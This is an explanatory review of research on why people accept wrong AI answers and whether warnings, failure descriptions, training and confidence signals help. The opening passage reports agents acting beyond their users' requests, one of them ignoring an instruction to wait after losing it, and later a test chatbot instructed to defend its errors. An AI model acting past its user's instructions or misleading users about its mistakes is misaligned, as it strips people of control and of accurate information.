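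Yue had first tried the agent on a small test inbox, where it had behaved well for weeks. Her real inbox was much larger. By her account, the agent ran out of room for the conversation and condensed it, losing her instruction to wait. An agent that asks for approval a hundred times can easily look like one that cannot act without it. Yue could not tell from her test which kind she had, because the test inbox held too little email to expose the problem.

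Both accounts come mainly from the users themselves, and nobody knows how many similar sessions end without trouble. Both users were right about their agents' skills, since Lemkin's could write software and Yue's could sort email. But they wrongly assumed that a request would restrict what the agent was able to do.

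## Do people err because they misjudge the AI or because they do not check?

Telling people about an AI system's limits can prevent only the mistakes they make because they misjudge the system. Steven Schwartz did not know that ChatGPT could invent a court decision, so a better understanding of chatbots might have stopped him. It might not have stopped the Alabama lawyer who made the same mistake two years later and had far more reason to know.

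### Four explanations for the same mistake

A programmer who accepts AI-written login code with a security flaw may believe that the AI almost never makes such mistakes. Or they may know that it makes them, but be answering messages instead of reading the code. They may have decided that the risk does not justify an afternoon of review, or they may have read every line and failed to recognize the flaw.

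The flawed code goes into the product in all four cases, so the outcome cannot show which explanation is right. But each one predicts something different if the programmer learns how often the AI's code is unsafe:

| Why the person accepts the wrong answer | If they learn the true error rate | What else might help |
|---|---|---|
| They think the AI is rarely wrong | They check more and catch more errors | Seeing the AI fail |
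| Their attention is elsewhere | Little changes | Fewer competing tasks, or errors that stand out |
| Checking seems to cost more than it is worth | Little changes, unless the true risk justifies the cost | Quicker checks, or more to lose from a mistake |
| They cannot tell a good answer from a bad one | They reject more answers, right and wrong alike | Better evidence, or a more expert reviewer |

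These causes can overlap, as when drivers stop watching the road because they expect the car to brake.

### When is a check worth making?

A simple rule shows how beliefs and costs combine. Checking is worthwhile when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the answer is wrong, as the person sees it, d is the chance that a check would find the error, L is the loss from an error that gets through, and c is the cost of checking.

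Suppose a check takes 5 minutes and finds 80% of errors, and a missed error takes an hour to fix. Checking saves time on average if the chance of an error is above 5 / (0.8 × 60), or about 10%.

| Believed chance of error | Time a check saves on average | Worth 5 minutes? |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.0 minutes | No |
| 5% | 2.4 minutes | No |
| 8% | 3.8 minutes | No |
| 15% | 7.2 minutes | Yes |

Someone who thinks the AI is wrong 5% of the time should start checking if they learn that the true figure is 15%, but someone whose estimate rises from 2% to 8% still has no reason to check, even though it has quadrupled. A researcher would conclude that the correction had worked if they measured only this second person's beliefs, and that it had failed if they measured only the person's behavior.

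The threshold also depends on the check. If checking took 2 minutes instead of 5, the threshold would fall to about 4%, and correcting the person's estimate of the error rate from 2% to 8% would give them a reason to check. If checking still took 5 minutes but the person could spot only one error in five, the threshold would rise to about 42%. They would then have little reason to check even an AI that was wrong a third of the time, and might do better not to use it.

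How much a person checks also depends on whose losses they count. The programmer gives up an afternoon to review the code, but the customers suffer most of the harm if an attacker steals their data. A programmer who counts only their own losses will check too little, even if they judge the AI accurately.

### Checking less when it costs more

People do seem to respond to how much effort checking takes. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five experiments with a total of 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. People working alone did about as well. The researchers did not tell participants how accurate the AI was and gave no feedback after the practice rounds, so that trust in the AI would stay roughly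 constant while the effort of checking changed.

When participants saw only the AI's chosen exit, they accepted more wrong answers on medium-sized mazes than on small ones. Drawing the AI's proposed path on the maze reduced these errors on the largest mazes, where it saved the most work, but not on small or medium ones. Giving the path as a list of directions ("left, up, right") did not help, probably because following the list took a lot of effort.

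In another of the experiments, 114 people earned one cent per correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They accepted fewer wrong answers when more money was at stake. The checking rule can explain this, but misjudging the AI hardly can, because the same people used the same AI in both halves. If the AI is wrong 20% of the time and a check always finds the error, checking a maze is worth 0.2 cents at the low rate and 10 cents at the high one. At the study's base pay of 20 cents a minute, those amounts justify less than a second of checking and 30 seconds, respectively.

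Vasconcelos and colleagues also tested a version in which the path turned blue after the AI had gone through a wall. None of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. But the blue path showed them that the answer was wrong instead of just making it easier to check, and an AI that could mark its own mistakes so reliably could also avoid them.

Anyone with enough patience can check a path through a maze. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about tasks where people could not recognize an error however long they looked, which may include some medical or legal questions.

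### When attention is elsewhere

Parasuraman and Manzey put more weight on attention. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier experiments, they concluded that people monitor automation poorly when they also have manual tasks competing for their attention. This happened to both experts and novices, and simple practice did not prevent it.

This account fits Skitka's flight simulations better than the others do. The students expected the aid to be wrong nearly one time in five, and they could check it with a glance at their gauges. Under the rule, they should have checked unless they cared very little about mistakes, but they mostly followed the aid even when the gauges contradicted it.

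Students in a simulator may care very little about the outcome. When they have a second task, each check also takes time away from it. Raising the stakes is one way to tell whether people skip checks deliberately or through a lapse in attention. Someone who has decided not to check will probably reconsider, while someone who has lost track of the display may not realize there is a decision to make.

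### Accepting advice despite lower trust

If people accepted only the advice they trusted, lowering their trust in wrong advice would prevent many of their errors. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) compared how much clinicians trusted an AI's advice with whether they accepted it. Fifty-nine nurses and nine physicians each reviewed 21 short fictional cases, each with a diagnosis and recommendation from an AI. Eleven of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation, rated their trust in it, and then learned whether it was right.

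Participants trusted the wrong recommendations 0.77 points less than the right ones on a seven-point scale. They still accepted half of the wrong ones (374 of 748). They rejected 16.5% of the right ones if missing answers count as rejections, or 13.2% excluding them.

The averages cannot show whether people knowingly accepted advice they distrusted. The average would fall by the same 0.77 points if participants who accepted a wrong recommendation trusted it as much as a right one, while those who rejected it trusted it about 1.5 points less. In that case, everyone would have acted on their trust. Choudhury and colleagues also caution that the result does not establish that individuals recognized the errors before accepting them. They suggest that people may accept a wrong recommendation because it seems plausible, saves effort or is hard to verify.

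Ignorance of the AI's general error rate is a less likely explanation, because participants repeatedly saw it fail. They accepted 41% of the first wrong recommendations they saw and 51% of the later ones, after the feedback had begun to reveal the AI's errors. The later cases were different and may have been harder to judge, so the increase does not show that the feedback had no effect.

Lack of time does not explain much either. Half of the participants had 45 seconds per case and accepted 50.5% of the wrong recommendations, while the other half had no limit and accepted 49.5%. Here too, the two groups saw different cases.

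Many participants may have been unable to tell which recommendations were wrong. The study did not test how well they could diagnose the cases without AI, and diagnosis is not usually a nurse's job. In an exploratory analysis, people with more than ten years' experience showed a larger gap in trust between right and wrong recommendations, and the gap was smaller for cases participants found difficult. Both results fit this explanation, but Choudhury and colleagues treat them only as ideas for further research.

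### What people do before they accept an error

Watching people work gives more clues about why they err than their final answers do. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) logged the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 people using a chatbot with planted errors. Participants ranked equipment for surviving on the moon or in a desert, summarized a scientific article and planned a trip to Copenhagen.

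In the trip-planning task, users who heavily overrelied on the chatbot typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, without editing. Those who relied on it less pasted one to three times and sometimes revised the text. In the article and trip-planning tasks, none of the groups with high overreliance began with a period of careful reading.

The logs do not show why people copied without editing, though it looks like a failure to check. Liu and colleagues note that users may not know that chatbots make things up, or may have little motivation, little time or no basis for judging the answer. Checking was also difficult in their study, because they had designed the tasks so that people would need the chatbot to finish within 15 minutes.

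By contrast, nine participants in the ranking task paused for a long time, typed and deleted text, and questioned the chatbot before accepting its wrong ranking. Their questions included "But there is no air on the moon?" One participant reported arguing with the chatbot until "it convinced me."

These people noticed a possible problem and tried to resolve it, so blind trust and inattention don't describe them well. Their mistake was to check by asking the chatbot. It had instructions to defend its errors, so asking had almost no chance of exposing one, which means d in the rule was close to zero. Schwartz did much the same when he asked ChatGPT whether his case was real. A user can doubt an answer and still wrongly expect the chatbot to admit a mistake when questioned.

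### Errors that people could not have caught

The last of the four explanations, inability, is easy to mistake for overtrust. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested people on questions about which the model GPT-5-mini was least confident. The questions ranged from reading comprehension to spotting deceptive AI behavior. One group answered without help, and another saw the model's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Their accuracy was:

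| | Without help | With the AI's top two answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI's own answer was right (46 questions) | 43.5% | 60.9% |
| AI's own answer was wrong (76 questions) | 19.3% | 24.6% |

The improvement in the second row could be due to chance, so the AI's help clearly worked only when the AI was right. Xu and colleagues attribute this to overreliance, because participants adopted the AI's suggestion 61% of the time when it was wrong.

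But people without help got about four in five of those questions wrong, so most had no correct answer to abandon. Participants who rejected a wrong suggestion were right only 28.9% of the time. Seeing the suggestions did not lower overall accuracy on these questions, although it should have if misplaced trust had been the main problem. The 12-point difference between the two improvements could also be due to chance.

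On 15 of the 191 low-confidence questions, however, the majority was right without the AI's help and wrong with it. Some of these questions were tedious, such as working through a long logical expression, and Xu and colleagues think that people used the AI's answer as a shortcut. The suggestions helped most when they made checking easier, for example by giving readers of a long story something specific to look for. This supports the view that people check less when checking takes more effort, but the researchers found the pattern by reading through the questions afterward and did not vary the effort required.

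### Experiments that could separate the explanations

An experiment could distinguish the four explanations if it did the following:

1. Have participants judge some cases without AI, to find out which errors they are able to recognize.
2. Tell a random half how often the AI is wrong on each kind of case.
3. Independently of that, make checking quick for half of the participants and slow for the others, and give half of them a second task to do at the same time.
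4. Record whether participants look at the evidence that would expose an error. Someone who looks and still accepts the answer has a different problem from someone who never looks.

If false beliefs about the AI cause most of the errors, learning its error rate should help most people. If people err mainly because checking takes too long, knowing the error rate should help little while checking is slow, and more once checking is quick enough to be worth doing given the true risk.

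Experiments rarely combine even two of these steps. Vasconcelos and colleagues varied how much effort checking took but not what people knew about the AI's accuracy. Choudhury and colleagues measured trust but not what participants could do alone. Xu and colleagues measured unaided performance, but in a different group of people, and did not vary beliefs or the effort of checking. The trial in physicians trained to use AI varied the advice but not the training. Liu and colleagues call for experiments that vary the possible causes directly.

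Asking people how likely each answer is to be wrong before they accept it would also help, and would be a much smaller change. Someone who says 30% and accepts the answer without checking has not mistaken the AI for a reliable one, while someone who says 2% may have. The question could itself make people more careful. In an experiment in *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* (Ren, 2026), a brief reflection prompt cut students' acceptance of wrong ChatGPT advice from 62.4% to 39.7%. So researchers would need a comparison group that does not get the question.

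## Do warnings, descriptions of failures and training reduce errors?

Chatbots often carry a notice like ChatGPT's "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Such a notice is easy to add, but it is the same for right and wrong answers, so it can't tell users which ones to check. Developers can give more specific guidance by describing the cases in which the system tends to fail, or by training people before they use it. These measures should help if people accept wrong answers because they misjudge the AI.

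A fair test has to count both kinds of mistake, accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice.

### General warnings

Kiyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested ChatGPT's notice on 186 fourth-year medical students. The students read three short cases and chose between two diagnoses for each. They then read an explanation, attributed to ChatGPT, of why the other diagnosis was correct, and could change their answer. Those who saw the notice switched 15.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for those who did not.

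This is weaker evidence against warnings than the title suggests. As Kiyak and colleagues point out, the students followed so little of the advice that a warning had little to reduce. The result is also too imprecise to rule out that the notice halved or doubled the odds of switching. Because the researchers wrote each case to fit both diagnoses, a switch was neither clearly right nor clearly wrong.

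In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) had US adults read a deliberately misleading article produced with ChatGPT. The article gave a one-sided case for trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich eventually benefit everyone. Participants then rated how much they agreed with statements on the subject and how much they trusted AI-generated information.

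The first experiment had 603 participants in six groups. ChatGPT's notice, shown after the article, had no significant effect on either rating. A longer passage, shown before the article, explained that AI can reproduce human biases and invent claims. People who read it trusted AI less, but the article influenced them about as much as it did people who saw no warning.

One possible reason is that the article's influence did not depend much on its source. It was about as persuasive under a human author's name, so a lower opinion of AI may not have made its arguments less convincing. Spearing and colleagues suggest that readers knew too little about economics to find its flaws.

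In the second experiment, with 620 people, a more detailed warning reduced the article's influence by 0.25 standard deviations, which could be due to chance (p = 0.071). A short correction shown after the article reduced its influence by 0.36 standard deviations. The correction described the article's evidence as largely incorrect and listed criticisms of the theory. The researchers could not distinguish the views of people who got both the warning and the correction from those of people who had never read the article. But someone has to find out that a text is wrong before they can write such a correction.

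Tech Policy Press' *A policy playbook to inoculate the public against AI text falsehoods* gives a more favorable view of advance warnings, reporting that brief explanations and reminders lower the perceived credibility of misinformation by 0.17 to 0.43 standard deviations. The 0.25 in the second experiment falls within that range, and a study with about 100 people per group would miss a real effect of that size more than half the time, so a small benefit is possible. But a warning that makes false information less credible might also make true information less credible, and Spearing and colleagues did not test whether people became less willing to accept accurate AI-generated articles.

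### A reminder to verify

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measured both kinds of mistake. They gave 400 online participants two logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and asked them to estimate how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. Participants answered, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The advice on the logic questions was wrong about half the time. For 100 participants, each piece of advice ended with a reminder to verify it.

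| | No reminder | Reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Logic: followed wrong advice | 56% | 44% |
| Logic: followed right advice | 66% | 71% |
| Estimation: fully adopted unhelpful advice | 32% | 21% |
| Estimation: fully adopted helpful advice | 47% | 39% |

On the logic questions, people with the reminder followed wrong advice less often and right advice no less often. Bo and colleagues divided the rate of following right advice by the rate of following wrong advice, and this ratio rose from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = 0.04).

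On the estimation task, people with the reminder followed both kinds of advice less, though the drop for helpful advice could be due to chance. If the measured drops are accurate, the reminder prevents 11 mistakes per 100 pieces of unhelpful advice and causes 8 per 100 pieces of helpful advice. If both kinds of mistake matter equally, the reminder does more good than harm only when more than about 42% of the advice is unhelpful (8 / (8 + 11)), and few people would use an AI that was unhelpful that often.

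The better result on the logic questions is weak evidence that the reminder helps. Bo and colleagues tested three interventions, including the reminder, and used three definitions of following advice on the estimation task, so they compared the ratio with the control group's 12 times. Only the reminder's result on the logic questions was statistically significant, and one such result in 12 could easily arise by chance. The reminder also did not significantly improve the accuracy of people's final answers.

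Participants saw the reminder only four times. Bo and colleagues note that people who see the same message on every answer may learn to ignore it, as happens with alarms that go off too often. They think the reminder may work best for new users or in products people use only occasionally.

### Describing where a system fails

A user who knows which cases an AI gets wrong can be suspicious of those and trust the rest. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested this with 225 online participants and three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, labeling satellite images and identifying birds. For each task, 25 people worked alone, 25 saw answers from a simulated AI, and 25 saw those answers along with descriptions of where the AI performed poorly.

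Each participant judged 30 cases. The AI was right on 19 of the 20 ordinary cases, but on only three of the ten cases from two problem groups. In the review task, the problem groups were very short reviews and reviews with more than three exclamation marks. In the bird task, they were two kinds of wren and two kinds of woodpecker. A description next to each of these ten cases gave the AI's accuracy on that type of case or how often the AI confused the two classes.

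On the review and bird tasks, people who had both the AI and the descriptions did better than people working alone. They did no better on satellite images, which people labeled about 90% correctly by themselves. But this comparison includes the benefit of the AI itself. People with the descriptions were not significantly more accurate overall than people who had only the AI on any of the three tasks.

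The descriptions clearly helped with only one of the six problem groups, the woodpeckers. People who saw only the AI's answers did worse on these birds than people working alone, and adding the descriptions made up the difference. The descriptions also made it obvious what to do, because a person who knows that the AI mixes up two species can consider the other one.

People can know about an AI's weakness and still fail to use that knowledge, as they did in the review task. If an AI is right about only 20% of reviews with many exclamation marks, a person who reverses its verdict every time will be right about 80% of them. Someone who reversed the AI's verdict on both problem groups and followed it on everything else would have got 26 of the 30 reviews right, four more than the AI. Participants on average scored below the AI, and the descriptions made no significant difference on either group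 of reviews. Cabrera and colleagues think people did not know whether to override the AI even when they knew it was likely to be wrong.

The descriptions did not seem to make people reject good advice. On the ordinary reviews, where the AI was nearly always right, people given the descriptions were about 7 percentage points more accurate than those given only the AI. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that people relied on the AI more elsewhere once they knew where it failed, although the difference was not statistically significant. Ratings of the AI's helpfulness and trustworthiness also did not differ significantly, so developers may be able to admit specific weaknesses without putting users off.

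The experiment may exaggerate how much descriptions would help in a real product. The researchers told everyone who used the AI that it was 90% accurate, but it was right on only 73% of the cases they saw. The descriptions therefore partly corrected a false impression that the experiment created.

### How developers find and write the descriptions

The usual way to find a weak spot is to test a system on many cases with known answers and look for groups of cases where it makes more mistakes than average. Cabrera and colleagues list software that searches for such groups automatically, and systems that collect reports of failures from the public. They recommend that descriptions of failures be short, give people something they can act on, and cover only the most common or serious failures, because people stop reading frequent alerts.

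Descriptions of known failures let people work around them until developers can fix them. The training data needed for a fix may be expensive or hard to obtain, and fixing one failure can cause others.

Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, automated the search. Their method looks for cases in which people use the AI badly, which are not always the ones in which the AI does badly:

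1. **Record what people do.** One set of data shows how accurate people are alone, and another shows when they choose to use the AI's answer.
2. **Group similar cases.** A program represents each case as a list of numbers, so that similar cases have similar numbers, and searches for groups in which people would gain most from changing their habits.
3. **Describe each group.** An LLM receives descriptions of some cases inside the group and some outside it, and writes a summary of what sets the group apart.
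4. **Correct the description.** The program finds cases outside the group that fit the summary and cases inside that do not. The LLM then revises the summary.

In one example, the LLM first summarized a group of roads as highways at night in various kinds of weather, leaving out that they had little traffic. It added this detail after the program supplied counterexamples, including a busy city street at night.

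The gain from teaching a rule about a group of cases is the number of mistakes people make with their current habits, minus the number they would make if they followed the rule. Suppose people ignore the AI on 100 cases and get 70 right, while the AI gets 90 right. A rule to use the AI on these cases would prevent 20 mistakes. If people already used the AI on all of them, the rule would prevent no mistakes.

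### Why chatbots are harder to describe

A bird classifier does one job, so its developer can test it on pictures of every species it should recognize and count its mistakes. A chatbot is harder to test because people ask it about almost anything, and many of their questions have no agreed answer. A list of all its known weak spots would be too long to read, and one short enough to remember might be so vague ("it sometimes gets the law wrong") that it would be just another general warning.

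Describing only some of an AI's failures could increase overreliance when most of its weaknesses are unknown. Cabrera and colleagues suspect that people trust an AI more on cases without a description. If they are right, users may take the absence of a warning as a sign that an answer is safe. Ibrahim and colleagues also warn that LLMs can create an illusion of universal competence because they respond to every kind of request.

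Descriptions can also become outdated, because an update can create new weak spots as well as remove old ones. GPT-6.1 Sol's results on satellite images showed this. Cabrera and colleagues propose issuing new descriptions with each update, which would require the developer to repeat the tests. Many LLM failures are also inconsistent, so even an accurate description may give only the odds of a mistake.

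These problems are smaller for an organization that uses an LLM for one purpose. An airline could write a few hundred questions about its refund policy, check the model's answers, and repeat the test whenever the model changes.

### Teaching people when to rely on AI

Mozannar and colleagues taught each of their rules in a lesson. Participants first judged an example with the AI's help and learned whether they and the AI had been right. They then saw the rule, more examples of the same kind, and how well people and the AI did on them. At the end, participants repeated the lessons they had got wrong.

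The researchers tested the lessons on two tasks. In one, participants had to say whether a blurred picture of a road contained a traffic light. In the other, they answered exam questions with help from GPT-3.5. About 50 people took part in each version of the traffic-light task. The average accuracy was:

| | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
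| People with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| People with AI and rules shown beside the cases, no lessons | 81.4% | 69.8% |

The lessons raised accuracy on traffic lights by 5.4 percentage points (p = 0.042 after correction for multiple comparisons). Participants chose the AI's answer more often after the lessons, in 25.5% of cases instead of 16.5%, so the lessons did not work by making people warier. The results do not show separately how much wrong advice participants accepted and how much right advice they rejected.

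It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the rules. Another group practiced with feedback on examples selected by a different method, but saw no rules. Their accuracy was 80.4%, not significantly higher than without lessons. Mozannar and colleagues infer that familiarity with the task cannot explain the whole gain. But the two kinds of lesson differed by only 2.2 points, which could easily be due to chance, so practice with feedback may have produced much of the benefit.

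On the exam questions, the lessons had no effect. Mozannar and colleagues point out that GPT-3.5 was far better than the participants and that its explanations sometimes included statements that it did not know the answer. Another likely reason is that learning about an AI's weakness in a subject is of little use to people who are even weaker in it. All participants in both experiments first received a summary of the AI's accuracy, so the comparison measured only what the lessons added.

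An experiment by Chiang and Yin (2022) also suggests that the effect of training depends on how good people already are at the task. They gave laypeople tutorials about machine learning models before asking them to make decisions with one. Some tutorials helped people who were good at the task to rely less on the model for cases unlike its training data, but people who were worse at the task did not change how much they relied on it.

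A longer course may not be enough either, since the physicians with 20 hours of AI training still scored lower when ChatGPT's advice was flawed.

### The consultants who learned to prompt

Training in how to use an AI can leave out when not to use it. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and colleagues ran an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Some worked without AI, some had GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 with an overview of how to write good prompts.

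The researchers gave about half of the consultants creative tasks that GPT-4 did well, such as proposing a new product. Both groups with AI produced better work than the group without it, and the AI group that had seen the overview did slightly better than the one that had not.

The other consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet and interviews with managers. The researchers had designed this task to be outside GPT-4's ability. The spreadsheet figures alone suggested the wrong answer, and consultants needed details from the interviews to find the right one. About 84% of the consultants without AI answered correctly, compared with about 70% of those with only GPT-4 and 60% of those who had also seen the overview.

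The gap between 70% and 60% could be due to chance, because each group had only about 125 people. The overview did not prevent the harm and may have added to it. Consultants who had just learned to get better answers from GPT-4 may have used it more or doubted it less. Similarly, people who watched the longer video about a writing assistant accepted more of its flawed suggestions. A company that judged the overview only by the creative tasks would have concluded that it worked.

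### Testing the 2026 review

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed 18 studies of people using AI to complete a task. They concluded that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects, and that information about where an AI fails looks more promising. They also found no study that had varied the category of content to test whether people check some subjects more carefully than others.

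The conclusion that warnings change awareness more readily than behavior mostly holds up. Blanchard and colleagues describe the experiment by Bo and colleagues as the most direct evidence for it, but that experiment did not measure awareness of errors, and its reminder changed behavior on the logic questions. Spearing and colleagues provide better support, because their longer warnings lowered trust in AI but did not significantly change the article's influence.

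The evidence that more specific information helps is weaker than the review implies. Blanchard and colleagues write that descriptions of an AI's failures improved error checking and appropriate reliance in all three of Cabrera and colleagues' tasks. But Cabrera and colleagues measured accuracy, and the descriptions significantly improved it over the AI alone only in the woodpecker task. The review places only two other studies in the same category. The consultants' experiment gave training in prompting, and the other study, on political debates with GPT-4, did not introduce any AI errors.

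Whether any study varied the category of content depends on what counts as a category. Cabrera and colleagues mixed cases the AI handled well with cases it handled badly, and the consultants' experiment included tasks within and beyond GPT-4's abilities. Mozannar and colleagues, whom the review does not include, drew exam questions from 14 subjects, including five in which the AI was unusually good and five in which it was unusually bad. None of these experiments tested whether people become more careful on their own when a subject seems risky, such as a drug dose rather than a film recommendation, so the review's conclusion holds for that narrower question.

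The review also shows why it is hard to tell how an intervention works. By the review's classification, all 18 studies examined whether people relied on the AI, but only six examined whether they checked its answers, and only two examined whether they doubted them. So if a warning has no effect, the results rarely show at which step it failed.

### Do the gains last, and do they reach real work?

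The experiments that found a benefit tested people in the same session as the reminder, description or lesson. Cabrera and colleagues found that people given descriptions became more accurate over the 30 cases in the review and bird tasks, so the effect did not fade immediately. They did not test whether people still knew the AI's weaknesses a week later, or once the descriptions were removed.

Evidence from everyday work is scarce. Bo and colleagues cite a study in which a disclaimer reduced students' reliance on incorrect LLM guidance in a classroom, a setting closer to ordinary use than an online experiment. The consultants were professionals doing realistic work, but the researchers had written the tasks and knew the right answers. Blanchard and colleagues found few field studies of the chatbots that organizations offer to customers, patients or employees. Outside an experiment, an organization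 that posts a disclaimer may also advertise its chatbot as reliable, which could cancel the disclaimer's effect.

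## Do confidence signals, sources and explanations reduce errors?

An AI system can attach information to each answer, such as a confidence score, a phrase like "I'm not sure," a citation or an explanation. Unlike a general disclaimer, this information can help users identify which answers to doubt, even if they don't know which kinds of questions the system tends to get wrong.

In the first section's example of 100 cases, the AI handles 80 routine cases better than a person and 20 unusual ones worse. If the AI says it is unsure on exactly the 20 unusual cases, a user who decides those alone and follows the AI on the rest will get 87 right, without having to know what makes a case unusual. If the AI instead says it is unsure on 20 random cases, the same user will get about 79 right, one fewer than by always following the AI. A user who could solve only 8 of the unusual cases alone, the same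 number as the AI, would gain nothing even if the AI flagged exactly those cases. Confidence signals therefore reduce errors only if they track correctness and the user has a better way to decide the flagged cases.

A signal improves *discrimination* if it widens the gap between how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. If both rates fall by the same amount, people have just become more cautious, which helps only when the AI is wrong often enough.

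### What LLMs know and what people think they know

When an LLM answers a multiple-choice question, it gives each option a probability, and these probabilities are a fairly good guide to whether its answer is right. Users normally see only the text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how much of this information the text gives them. In the first experiment, 122 people read questions, each with an LLM's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

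The researchers measured discrimination by pairing every right answer with every wrong one and counting how often the right answer had received the higher confidence. Guessing would give 50%.

| | LLM's own probabilities | People reading its explanations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (multiple choice) | 75% | 59% |
| PaLM 2 (multiple choice) | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-4o mini (trivia) | 78% | 59% |

People also overestimated the LLMs' accuracy. The choice of questions may have contributed, because Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many on which the LLMs had low confidence. The LLMs got only 50% to 63% right, so someone who expected their usual performance would have overestimated them. The choice of questions does not explain why people were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, which should have been easier with such a wide mix.

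In a second experiment with 179 people, the researchers told the LLMs to say that they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure, regardless of their actual confidence. People's estimates rose with the confidence the LLMs expressed and with the length of the explanation. But long explanations did not make people better at telling right answers from wrong ones (54%, compared with 57% when they saw only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure").

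Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at the judgments in which the wording happened to match the LLM's real confidence. In this subset, people estimated the LLMs' accuracy more closely and were better at spotting wrong answers. This simulates an LLM whose wording always matches its confidence, but no participant used such an LLM. People who did might pay more attention to the wording once they found it reliable.

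Although matched wording improved participants' estimates, it did not make their own answers in the multiple-choice experiments more accurate. They agreed with the LLM 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the LLM was right on 39% of the same questions. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but did not know a better one. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a similar result from Zhang and colleagues, whose participants struggled with the cases on which the AI had low confidence.

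Steyvers and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why an LLM with reasonable probabilities would write overconfident explanations. Developers train LLMs on people's preferences between answers, and people tend to prefer long, detailed ones. An LLM may also generate support for whatever answer it has already written, because that is the most likely continuation. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a research review, reports that LLMs rarely hedge without prompting and strongly overstate their confidence when asked for it.

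### "I'm not sure, but"

People rely much more on an LLM's answers when it sounds confident. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's," 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's," and 96% of those that began "I am certain it's."

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested whether expressions of uncertainty prevent mistakes. They asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any resources they liked. Most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four of the eight. Some participants saw a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like," at the start of half the AI's answers, and others saw an impersonal one, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like."

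| Participants' accuracy | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI that never hedged | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person group, answers without the hedge | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person group, answers with the hedge | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group, answers without the hedge | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| Impersonal group, answers with the hedge | 83.1% | 48.0% |

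Overall accuracy was 72.8% in the first-person group, compared with 63.9% for people whose AI never hedged. The impersonal group reached 67.9%, an improvement that could be due to chance.

The researchers placed the hedges at random, so the hedges were unrelated to whether an answer was right. Any benefit had to come from how people responded to them. In the first-person group, people reported relying on their own internet search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. Because they could look things up, a hedge that made them more cautious could also help them find errors.

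Random hedges would still do harm in a more accurate system. In the first-person group, a hedge lowered participants' accuracy by 3.0 points when the AI was right and raised it by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong. These effects cancel out when the AI is wrong on about 26% of the answers it hedges (3.0 / (3.0 + 8.4)). The same calculation for the impersonal hedge gives about 43%. An AI that is right 90% of the time should therefore hedge only where it is much more likely than usual to be wrong. These thresholds are rough because the accuracy figures come from an exploratory analysis.

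The first-person group did better on unhedged wrong answers (43.6%) than people whose AI never hedged (33.0%), so the hedges may have made them more careful in general. Hedging some answers might still make some people trust the rest too much. One participant wrote, "If the AI seemed confident I assumed he was correct most of the time." The first-person group was also less inclined to use the system again, rating this 2.91 out of 5 compared with 3.25, which gives companies a reason to avoid first-person hedges.

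More detailed signals are not necessarily better. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that marking uncertainty word by word made people agree with an AI more often without helping them detect errors. When the AI showed its uncertainty about relations within the answer, people clicked fewer links and did fewer web searches. They seem to have used the signal instead of checking, whereas the hedges in Kim and colleagues' experiment encouraged people to check.

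### Learning to read a confidence score

An AI that always sounds too sure could still be useful if people learned to discount what it says. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether people can learn this, using 200 participants and 50 rounds. In each round, an AI gave an answer about which color of moving dots was most common, along with a confidence score. Participants judged whether the AI was right and then learned whether their judgment was correct. The colors were equally common, so the score was the only useful clue.

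The AI was right half the time. Its confidence scores were too high for one group and too low for another. For a third group, the scores were reversed, so high confidence meant the answer was probably wrong.

| AI's confidence scores | Accuracy in first ten rounds | Accuracy in last ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

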